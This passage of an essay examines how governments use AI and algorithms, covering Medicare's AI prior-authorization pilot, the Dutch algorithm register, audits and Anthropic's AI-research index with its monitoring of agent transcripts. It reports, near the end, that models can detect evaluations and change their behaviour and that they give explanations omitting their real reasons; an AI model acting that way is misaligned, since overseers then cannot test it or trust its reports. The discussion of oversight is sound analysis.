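In January 2026 CMS also began using AI to review certain treatments before Medicare pays for them. Providers in traditional Medicare generally submit claims after treating a patient (Congressional Record, 2026). Under the new programme, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington must either request approval in advance for selected services or face a medical review before payment. CMS plans to test the programme for six years.

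Private technology companies use AI to assess the requests and issue initial decisions. CMS told PYMNTS that a licensed clinician must approve any refusal (*Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*). A doctor can resubmit a refused request. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the doctor can formally appeal only after providing the treatment and submitting a claim. Someone therefore has to risk paying for the treatment first.

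The companies have a financial interest in refusing because CMS's published payment rules let them earn money for each refusal that is not later overturned. The amount is based on what Medicare usually spends on the service in that region. EFF, a digital rights group that obtained internal records, reports that a poor quality score cuts a company's payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands. It receives 1,000 requests, 200 of which break Medicare's rules. If it refuses only those 200, it earns $20,000. If it also refuses 100 valid requests and doctors get 60 of those refusals overturned, 240 refusals stand and it earns $24,000. A 10 percent penalty reduces that to $21,600, still more than it would earn by being accurate. The example ignores the cost of handling disputes and the risk of losing the contract. According to DLA Piper, Medicare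 previously paid auditors a share of what they recovered, and their denials created a large backlog of appeals.

Early results are somewhat concerning. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and one, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS required Virtix to submit a plan to correct its performance. A high refusal rate doesn't prove the refusals were wrong, because CMS chose services it suspected doctors were overusing, and some requests may have lacked documents. The share of refusals that reviewers later overturn would be better evidence, though it would miss patients who gave up.

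*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Cantwell's office, reports longer waits at hospitals in Washington State. The senator is a critic of the programme, and the figures come from a hospital association, whose members have an interest in fewer checks. Doctors who had at least 80 percent of their requests approved learned in June that they would be exempt for a year, according to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026).

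Independent analysts expect limited savings and disruption at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* analyzed Medicare claims from 2019 to 2025 for the selected services. Most of the spending was on skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds. Higher prices drove much of the growth in spending, and KFF notes that prior authorization can prevent unnecessary treatment but has no direct effect on prices.

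### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Both governments rely on human review as a safeguard. The UK government said in May 2025 that officials would "always" review Consult's themes and how it sorted responses into them. By December the Department for Transport had concluded that reviewers should check the themes its own tool produced, but that formally checking how the tool sorted answers could be optional. Scottish officials also told the Consult team that they would prefer not to check every answer. They had spent a median of 23 seconds on each, which may be enough for a short answer, and they took longer over long ones.

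Experiments suggest that even experts often fail to correct wrong advice from AI. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group chose the right rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a course on AI. Doctors who received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for those who received advice without deliberate errors.

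These results don't show that people trust computers more than they trust colleagues. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it fitted ethnic stereotypes. The civil servants did not, perhaps because the researchers tested them soon after the childcare benefits scandal.

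Review can also make results worse when the person overrules good advice. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. So a clinician who signs WISeR refusals might correct the software's mistakes or confirm them, and readers can't tell which from the signature alone. Clinicians who work for the companies that earn money from refusals also have less reason to object.

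An agency could find out by having some reviewers work without seeing the software's answer. For the water review, reviewing 1,000 responses this way, at a minute each, would have taken about 17 hours, less than the 22 hours experts spent checking Consult's work.

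## Making states and automated systems observable to citizens

An agency that tests its own software can find out how often the software is wrong, but the people affected learn this only if the agency tells them. Reciprocal legibility is the degree to which citizens can see and check the states and automated systems that observe them. The Netherlands tries to increase it through a public register of government algorithms, and Estonia through a log that shows people which agencies have used their records.

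### The Dutch algorithm register

The Dutch government launched its Algorithm Register in 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. Agencies describe what each algorithm does, whether it is in use and whether anyone has assessed its effects. They also label it as a high-risk AI system, an "impactful" algorithm or neither. The register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed about 1,450 descriptions from 513 affiliated organizations on 5 June 2026, up from 675 at the start of 2025.

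No Dutch law requires agencies to fill in the register, and in September 2025 the interior ministry told parliament that it saw no need for one yet (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). Central government relied on deadlines instead, and reported an agreement to register all its high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025 (Dutch government, 2025). The data protection authority wants registration to be mandatory (Privacy-Web, *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*), and in March 2026 it was still worried about slow progress (MLex, *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government*, 2026).

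It is hard to tell how complete the register is. In October 2024 the national audit office reported that 70 government organizations had used 433 AI systems, of which only 5 percent were in the register. That figure overstates the gap, because DataGuidance notes that 167 of the systems were still experimental and that agencies did not have to register all of them. But agencies also judge how risky their own systems are, and Ewout Irrgang of the audit office saw "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky", which would spare agencies the strict EU rules (Dutch News, 2024).

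By June 2026 the Algorithm Register listed 41 high-risk systems, 653 impactful algorithms and 757 others. The high-risk count may be low because the government has few such systems, or because agencies are choosing milder labels. Roughly four in ten of the country's 342 municipalities had published nothing, and a reader can't tell whether they have no algorithms or haven't described them. Some entries are also incomplete. In one copy of the register, the tax administration listed an algorithm for provisional income tax assessments as in use but left the impact assessment field blank.

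Even a complete register would not tell a taxpayer whether an algorithm had selected her return for checking. *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026) reports that the agencies questioned in a 2025 study said their decisions did not mention this, though some were working on it. The study was small, and the ministry warns against generalizing from it. Interviewees also said that agencies did not keep or share the results of these selections. This stops one office from passing its suspicions about someone to another, as the Dutch benefits office did when it gave risk scores to fraud investigators. But it may also leave the taxpayer with no record to inspect if she complains later.

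In July 2026 the government was still waiting for research on whether to tell people individually. The interior ministry's 2025 letter reports how fast the register has grown but cites no case of someone using it to correct a decision.

### Estonia's data tracker

Estonian agencies exchange records through a shared system called X-Road. Since 2017, a tool called the data tracker has let people log in to the state's website and see which organization used their data, when and for what purpose. Someone might see that the unemployment office looked up her address on Tuesday. The tracker covers only databases whose owners have connected them to it, and investigators' searches can stay hidden.

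Estonia's data tracker shows a person what happened to her records, so she can ask an agency to explain a search she doesn't recognize. The country's data protection inspectorate has fined police officers and health workers for looking people up out of curiosity, though agencies' own checks can also uncover such cases. The tracker is much less useful for correcting decisions, because it shows that an official opened a file but not what the official concluded or what a model calculated from it. A Dutch parent with a similar log would have seen that the benefits office had read her file, but would not have seen her risk score.

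Britain's version is closer to the Dutch register. Since February 2024, government policy, though not law, has required departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. By January 2025 the government had published only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee.

### Descriptions, reasons and tests

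A government can publish a description of a system, explain a single decision, or let an outsider test how well the system works. The table shows what a woman would learn from each if an algorithm had selected her tax return.

| | What she can learn | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The tax office uses a model to choose returns to check | Whether it chose hers |
| Reason | It chose hers because her deductions rose sharply | Whether it often makes mistakes |
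| Outside test | It wrongly flags one group more often than another | Whether it was wrong about her |

The reasons given for individual decisions can expose a general problem if other people hear about them. Few people heard about the early rulings against Robodebt because the tribunal did not publish them.

A test requires far more cases than any one person has. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people in one group and 15 percent in another. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester needs about

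$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.10\times0.90+0.15\times0.85)}{(0.15-0.10)^2}\approx 680$$

honest people from each group. The tester also has to know who was honest, so the agency must have checked some people whom the model did not flag.

The national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, ran tests of this broader kind for its 2022 report *Algoritmes getoetst*, and six of nine government algorithms failed its basic requirements. In February 2026 justice inspectors criticized the probation service for using error-ridden algorithms to assess whether offenders would reoffend (Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026)). A register is unlikely to reveal such problems, because the agency writes the description and may not know about the errors.

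### Audits and village meetings

The best evidence that outside inspection changes officials' behaviour comes from studies of corruption. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), by the economist Benjamin Olken, reports an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Officials in randomly chosen villages learned before construction that government auditors would inspect the project. Elsewhere the chance of an audit was about 4 percent. Separately, some villages were randomly chosen to receive hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending, and some of these villages also received anonymous comment forms.

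To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated how much material the roads contained. Olken's team combined these estimates with local prices and wages, then compared the result with what officials claimed to have spent. The team also built short test roads to learn how much material normally gets lost during construction.

In villages that were not guaranteed an audit, about 28 percent of the reported spending was missing. Guaranteeing an audit reduced this to about 19 percent. Invitations brought more people to meetings but had little effect on the total amount missing.

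Residents reduced theft of wages. A worker who hasn't been paid knows it and has a strong reason to complain. Missing gravel takes an engineer to detect and harms each villager only a little, so people can leave the complaint to somebody else. Officials could also influence who took part. The comment forms reduced theft when schools distributed them, but not when village officials did.

An audit can still catch an official who controls the meeting. Suppose he can steal $2,000, would lose $10,000 if caught, and has a 50 percent chance of being caught if his project is audited. If the chance of an audit is 4 percent, his expected loss is only $200, so stealing pays. If an audit is certain, his expected loss is $5,000, which is more than he would gain. The real audits did not stop all theft, and they also led officials to give more of the jobs to relatives, which was harder to prove improper.

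Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery in 2003 and auditing how they spent federal money. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared mayors whose audit reports came out before the 2004 election with mayors whose reports came out afterwards. Where auditors had found two instances of corruption, publishing the report before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. In municipalities with a local radio station, the reduction was about 11 points.

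Brazil's audit lottery sometimes picked the same municipality twice. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan compared municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. The earlier audit had reduced corruption by 8 percent, which they attributed mostly to officials' fear of legal punishment rather than of losing votes. In relative terms, the reduction was much smaller than Indonesia's, which was nearly a third. The difference makes sense, because the Indonesian officials knew auditors were coming, while a Brazilian mayor faced only a small chance of another audit.

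Scrutiny by residents has a mixed record elsewhere too. Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson (2009) reported that child deaths fell by a third in Ugandan communities that received information about their local clinic and agreed on improvements with its staff. But Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson tested a similar programme in many more places and found no effect on child deaths.

### Cheats, unread records and trade secrets

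Publishing an algorithm's criteria can help people cheat. The Dutch central government plans to register its risk-selection algorithms by the end of 2026, but agencies may leave out criteria that fraudsters could exploit, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026). Agencies must be able to justify such omissions, according to a November 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer. The exception is sensible, since participants in the Nairobi experiment changed their phone habits once they knew the app's formula. But it doesn't justify hiding a system's error rate, and an auditor could examine the withheld criteria in confidence.

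Few people will read the records an agency publishes. At ten minutes each, the 1,450 Dutch entries would take about 240 hours to read. Journalists, researchers and auditors are more likely to read them than someone who has just received a tax bill. In Brazil, audit reports had more effect where a radio station could pass on the findings.

Private developers may also refuse to explain their software. The Dutch data protection authority warns that developers, through their algorithms, increasingly make choices that the law left to government agencies (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). In the United States, some judges use COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed its use even though the company kept the method secret. The court required written warnings and forbade judges from letting the score decide a sentence.

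*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that forced disclosure would solve much of this problem because COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model. Outsiders can sometimes test such a tool without seeing the formula. The news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Florida and checked who was later charged with another crime. Among defendants who were not charged again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score predicted reoffending equally well for both groups, which is a different definition of fairness.

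### Inspecting AI companies

Rost compares six ways of governing AI and finds that disclosure helps less as the systems become more capable, but acknowledges that the rules for the most capable systems are also the weakest. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. Even full access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, does not solve this. Models that behave differently during evaluations resemble the English hospitals that prepared for inspections, which is a reason to examine records of ordinary use as well as test results.

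Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for withholding information or giving misleading answers. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn much less than the regulator. In Illinois, a law on audits of AI developers gives outside inspection a firmer basis than a company's promise.

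In the rest of the United States, inspection depends largely on such promises. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI, which is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes internal controls and an external auditor.

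Evaluators who work inside a company could see far more than a regulator reading its documents, but their value depends on who chooses and pays them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to make such false reports, and the factories reduced their pollution.

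An AI company that selects its evaluators, decides what they may see and can end their access has the kind of power over them that the Gujarat factories had over their auditors before the reform. Concern for its reputation may restrain the company, and one that invites criticism may well want honest answers. A regulator could strengthen the arrangement by assigning evaluators itself and letting them publish their findings without the company's approval, though the findings would also need to have consequences, as in Indonesia.

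### Some opacity towards the state

Even a perfect access log doesn't reduce what a government can see. In 1943, Japanese Americans in Washington could have learned from such a log that the Census Bureau had given their addresses to the Treasury, but the Treasury would still have had the addresses. Alston and Carugati, in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, therefore argue that people also need some protection from being seen. They use "opacity" for how much of people's lives the state cannot see in practice, regardless of what legal protections people have. A state needs to see enough to tax and protect people, but if it sees too much, it may lose the trust and cooperation it depends on.

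One argument is that new technology tends to make people easier for governments to observe, because governments adopt it faster than courts and legislatures can respond. Later rules usually limit future collection without undoing what officials have already done with the data. The US government was collecting phone records in bulk by 2006, but the public learned of it only in 2013, and Congress restricted it in 2015.

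In their account, people can become less opaque to the state even if courts and legislatures are unbiased. Suppose each year's ruling misses the right balance by one unit, equally often in favour of privacy and in favour of the state. If later governments reverse only the mistakes that favour privacy, the state's view of people grows by an average of half a unit a year, or five units in a decade. If half of the mistakes that favour privacy also survived, it would grow half as fast.

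The argument therefore depends on how much longer mistakes last when they favour the state, and Alston and Carugati support it with examples rather than measurements. Some of their evidence also counts against the argument. Encrypted messaging, which prevents even the company carrying a message from reading it, has spread quickly since 2013 without needing new laws.

Opacity can also do harm, because the secrecy that protects a dissident can hide a tax evader or a landlord who abuses his tenants. Alston and Carugati accept this, noting that one person may want her messages kept private and her stolen car found. They want legislatures and courts to decide openly how much opacity to allow, instead of leaving it to agencies' purchasing decisions, and they don't propose a correct amount themselves. Technology can ease the trade-off. With a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, someone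 can prove she is over 18 without revealing her name or date of birth. But Alston and Carugati warn that if checks become less intrusive, governments may face less resistance to demanding more of them.

Licence-plate cameras show how such a decision can be made without public debate. Flock Safety, an American company founded in 2017, has installed about 90,000 of them in roughly 6,000 municipalities, and police can search the combined records nationally. Each town bought cameras for its own reasons, and no electorate voted on the network as a whole. Oregon's law, the first comprehensive state law on such cameras, took effect only in March 2026. After reporters and campaigners drew attention to the size of the network, some towns refused the cameras or took them down.

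## Whether AI returns the view of society to human rulers

A government can collect more data about society without its ministers understanding society any better. Ministers rarely look at benefit claims or licence-plate records themselves. They read summaries, which software increasingly writes. When it does, the software builds a model of society, produces a summary from that model, and the minister decides based on the summary.

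### What a summary can carry

Suppose one of 1,024 equally likely districts has a food shortage. Identifying the district takes 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The ministry's model can identify which of eight regions has the shortage, which is 3 bits. Its weekly note to the minister gives only "north" or "south", which is 1 bit. The ministry then buys a better model that identifies the exact district.

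| | Old model | New model, same note | New model, note names the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model holds | 3 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| The minister learns | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Stays in the model | 2 bits | 9 bits | 7 bits |

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, has a general rule for such chains called the data-processing inequality. Let *S* be the condition of society, *M* what the model holds and *T* the summary. *I*(*S*;*M*) is the number of bits by which seeing *M* reduces uncertainty about *S*, on average. If the summary depends on society only through the model, then

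$$I(S;T) = I(S;M) - I(S;M \mid T) \le I(S;M)$$

The subtracted term is the information about society that is in the model but can't be worked out from the summary. It can't be negative, so the summary never contains more information about society than the model does. A minister who sees only the summary can't learn more about society than it contains, however clever she is. Turning the summary into a chart adds no information, and neither does asking an adviser to rewrite it if the adviser has seen nothing else.

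A better model can still help her without writing a longer note. If an earlier model had confused north and south a quarter of the time, its note would have carried only about 0.19 bits of information, while an accurate model's note would carry 1 bit. She can also question the model, and after reading "north" she could find the district with nine well-chosen yes-or-no questions. But she can't get more information from the model than it contains, and its answers will reflect its mistakes.

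To get past that limit, she needs information that did not come through the model. If a mayor she can trust writes that his district has run out of food, she has all 10 bits without using the model. If the model relies on phone records and the shortage is in a district with few phones, the model may place the shortage somewhere else. Questioning the model won't reveal the error, but a household survey, a complaint or a visit could. None of these has to be more accurate than the model overall, as long as it covers what the model misses.

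The inequality is about how much information a summary contains, not how useful it is. Ten million benefit records contain more information than any summary of them, but a minister with an hour to read will learn more from the summary.

### Giving overseers time to read

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the law professor Nicholas Caputo (2026) bases his case for AI on this shortage of reading time. He describes a "capability-accountability trap" that began in 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. A government needs experts to regulate anything so complicated, but judges, legislators and voters then struggle to follow what the experts are doing. While deliberating on an air pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

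American law requires agencies to keep records and give reasons for their decisions, and the records have become too long for one person to read. A recent revision of the limit on fine-particle pollution changed one number, but it took three years, attracted 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page explanation. Reading the comments at one minute each would take one person nearly six years of full-time work.

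Caputo uses "scrutability" to mean how well outsiders can understand the government, roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility. He interprets recent Supreme Court decisions as attempts to restore scrutability by simplifying government. In June 2026, for example, the Court ended the protection that had kept presidents from freely dismissing the heads of independent agencies, which makes it clearer who is responsible. Although this makes the government easier to follow, Caputo thinks it sacrifices expertise that the country needs.

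Caputo argues that AI could let overseers follow a complicated government without simplifying it. A congressional aide could ask which assumptions, if wrong, would reverse an agency's decision, then read the pages that support those assumptions. Caputo also wants a dossier on the purpose, tests and versions of each AI system that agencies use, and a new public procedure whenever an update effectively changes a rule. He would have courts defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, so no court could examine them all from scratch.

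Caputo acknowledges that this proposal would need testing in each field. It seems most promising when the software leads people to the evidence, so that an aide can open the cited page and catch a mistake in the summary. Checking matters because studies have found that summaries written by language models tend to leave out minority views and overstate conclusions.

Rulers have also always depended on clerks they could not fully check. Justinian's records of Apion's estates would have gone through Apion, and Mao got his harvest figures from officials who were afraid to report the truth. *Learning Like a State* (Fourcade and Gordon, 2020) mostly criticizes automated government but accepts that the traditional civil servant was often prejudiced and sometimes corrupt. A model has no estate to protect or promotion to win, but one trained on the harvest reports of 1958 would have repeated their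 exaggerations.

### States that need their citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues worry more that rulers will have no reason to observe society than that they will be unable to. Governments rely on people to pay taxes from their work, to serve as soldiers and police, and to apply the law as officials. Soldiers and police might refuse an order, and officials use some judgement. If AI did most of this work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Politicians might still formally make decisions, while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law means.

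In 1972, a strike by truck owners in Chile forced the government to find out who was short of fuel and food. If the trucks had driven themselves, a strike by drivers would have achieved nothing, but the owners could still have stopped the trucks. Automation would have moved power from drivers to owners before taking it away from people altogether.

The closest existing comparison Kulveit and colleagues offer is the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income and depends less on taxing its people. The evidence on whether oil weakens democracy is mixed. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after about 1980, once governments had taken over their oil industries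 from foreign companies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and it remained one, so established democracies might resist the same pressure from AI. But an oil state still needs people to staff its police and ministries, so the comparison may understate the danger.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect that people will need AI to review what AI does, because the systems will be too complex for them to review alone. This matters more if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the system it reviews. If five officials each misjudge 10 percent of cases independently, a majority will be wrong in about 0.9 percent of cases. If five copies of one model all misjudge the same 10 percent, the majority will be wrong in 10 percent of cases, and adding more copies won't help.

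### Categories that people can't see

People can respond to how officials categorize them only if they know about it. Indian castes petitioned the census for a higher rank because the ranking was public. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) argue that machine learning removes much of this open dispute. They use "high-tech modernism" to mean organizing society with algorithms that classify people. An algorithm may put someone in a group that has no name, observe how she reacts and then reclassify her. Her behaviour still influences the categories, but she doesn't know that it does.

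Their main example is credit in the United States. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged applicants by sex, race or marital status and avoided poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining. Farrell and Fourcade write that anyone who looked at a map could see redlining. Lenders later scored applicants individually, and some models now use signals as weak as a phone's average battery level. People with low phone batteries are unlikely to find each other and organize as residents of a redlined district can.

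The older system was less visible than this account suggests. A federal agency drew the best-known redlining maps in the 1930s and kept them largely out of public view. Congress didn't make lenders publish where they were granting mortgages until 1975, after neighbourhood groups had campaigned for it. American law also requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons they were turned down. So governments can make a hidden classification visible, though telling one applicant the reasons doesn't show how lenders treat everyone else.

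Fourcade and Gordon describe a different risk, that governments will take up whatever problems their data happens to show. They call a government that works this way a "dataist state". Scott's planners forced people into broad categories, whereas a dataist state collects data first and uses software to find the patterns. Italy has experimented with a tool that compares people's spending with their declared income. It can catch a shopkeeper who hides cash sales, but not a billionaire with an offshore trust, who never spends more than he declares. An official who relied on it might conclude that shopkeepers were the main tax problem.

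Fourcade and Gordon also expect firms to take over some of the state's functions. They argue that a state that presents itself mainly as a supplier of data and digital services invites competition from firms that are better at supplying them. American data brokers built businesses by digitizing public records, then sold some of the data back to the government. In 2019 the Department of Homeland Security said it would use private credit scores when deciding immigrants' green card applications.

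Some of the firms' most ambitious attempts have failed. In 2020, after long local opposition, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, gave up its plan for a sensor-filled district in Toronto, though it blamed the pandemic's economic effects. Facebook never launched its digital currency, Libra, which regulators resisted. But companies took over the first decision on some Medicare treatments by signing contracts with the agency that runs Medicare. Firms may gain more public power by working for governments than by competing with them.

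### An index rated by the model it measures

A recent example of software reporting on itself comes from an AI company. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its model, Claude, does. The stated aim was to give the public and governments a better view of AI companies.

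Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did not work fully autonomously in any area.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its research and development. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude researched how much of each kind of task AI was doing, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

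A modest bias in the ratings could change the result substantially. Suppose Claude led 10 percent of the work and collaborated on another 80 percent. If the grader mistook one in five of those collaborations for leading, the index would show 26 percent. But such a grader would presumably have made the same mistake in February. If Claude was collaborating on half of the work then, the index would have shown at least 10 percent, but it showed less than 1 percent. So leniency alone probably doesn't explain the rise, unless Claude collaborated on very little in February or Anthropic rated the two months differently. People could check the August figure by rating 400 random tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, which would estimate the true share to within about 4 percentage points.

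The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude finished its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 35 percent faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to study speed. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR's evidence included test scores of unreleased models, which don't depend on Claude's ratings. The finding supports the impression of rapid change but doesn't confirm the 26 percent.

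METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The second reason is a serious one for anyone worried about the pace of AI development, but the public still can't see the redacted evidence.

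METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models covered was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Such outside checks are rare. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

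Even Anthropic's own staff see only a small part of what its AI agents do. About 30,000 agents work at once on the company's most-used internal platform. Automated monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work a week and passes about 50 to people, or one in 2,000. If 1 percent of the flagged transcripts contained a serious problem, 1,000 transcripts would have one, and people would see at most 50 of them. That may be enough if the software picks the worst cases, but staff can find out whether it does only by also reading some transcripts it did not pick.

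### Rulers, companies or nobody

People who say that AI "sees" more of society may mean that rulers see more, that a company sees more, or that a machine holds information no human can use. All three can occur in the same ministry, and each needs a different remedy.

| Who sees more | What happens when someone asks for an explanation | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers | An official can trace the result to the evidence | Regular checks against other sources |
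| A company | Only the supplier can explain the result | Contracts and laws that require disclosure |
| No human | Even the developers can't explain the result | A simpler model, or independent measurement of its effects |

Officials may claim that nobody can explain a result when somebody could. Fourcade and Gordon recount how a new budgeting tool in Idaho cut the Medicaid benefits of disabled people. It took four years and a class action with 4,000 plaintiffs to discover that the cause was gross mistakes in a simple spreadsheet, which a person could have read at any time. A court or legislature should therefore ask to see the calculation before accepting that no human can understand it.

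Rulers see more only if someone checks the summaries against evidence that did not come from the model. This need not be expensive. If inspectors visit 100 randomly chosen households that a model has classified as receiving the right benefit and find no mistakes, they can be fairly confident that the model is wrong about fewer than 3 percent of such households.

People also need reasons they can dispute. A complaint may correct one decision, and it also gives the government information that its model lacked. If people don't know that software made a decision about them, they may not complain, and a minister could wrongly assume they are satisfied.

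Finally, someone has to be able to act on the information. Peng Dehuai warned Mao about conditions in the countryside and lost his job. Fourcade and Gordon want governments to "see like a citizen", partly by giving the people affected a say in what to measure, for example through citizen panels. They admit this may sound like wishful thinking. Giving them a say would at least give some power to people who have a reason to use the information.

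### Has anyone ever understood the whole?

One objection is that governments and economies have worked without any single person understanding the whole, so it may not matter that nobody understands the AI inside them. Hayek's manufacturers could respond to a rise in the price of tin without knowing its cause. Caputo makes a similar point about courts, which review whether an agency's reasoning is plausible without matching the agency's expertise. The good regulator theorem doesn't require an official to hold the model either.

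The objection is right that complete understanding is too high a standard. But in earlier institutions, each part of the work usually had someone who understood it and could explain it, refuse to do it or tell a newspaper about it. An investigator could go from one person to the next. If software does several connected parts, there may be nobody to ask about any of them, even though the institution looks the same from outside.

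In some ways, software is easier to investigate than people. Journalists could test Rotterdam's welfare model by changing one characteristic at a time, which nobody can do with a caseworker. But asking a model for its reasons is less reliable than testing it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, but almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. People also misreport their reasons, so investigators need records made at the time. The Australian royal commission could establish that the government's lawyers had warned against Robodebt because their advice was in writing. If software had drafted the scheme and checked it against the law, the commission would have needed the software's logs and a copy of the version used.
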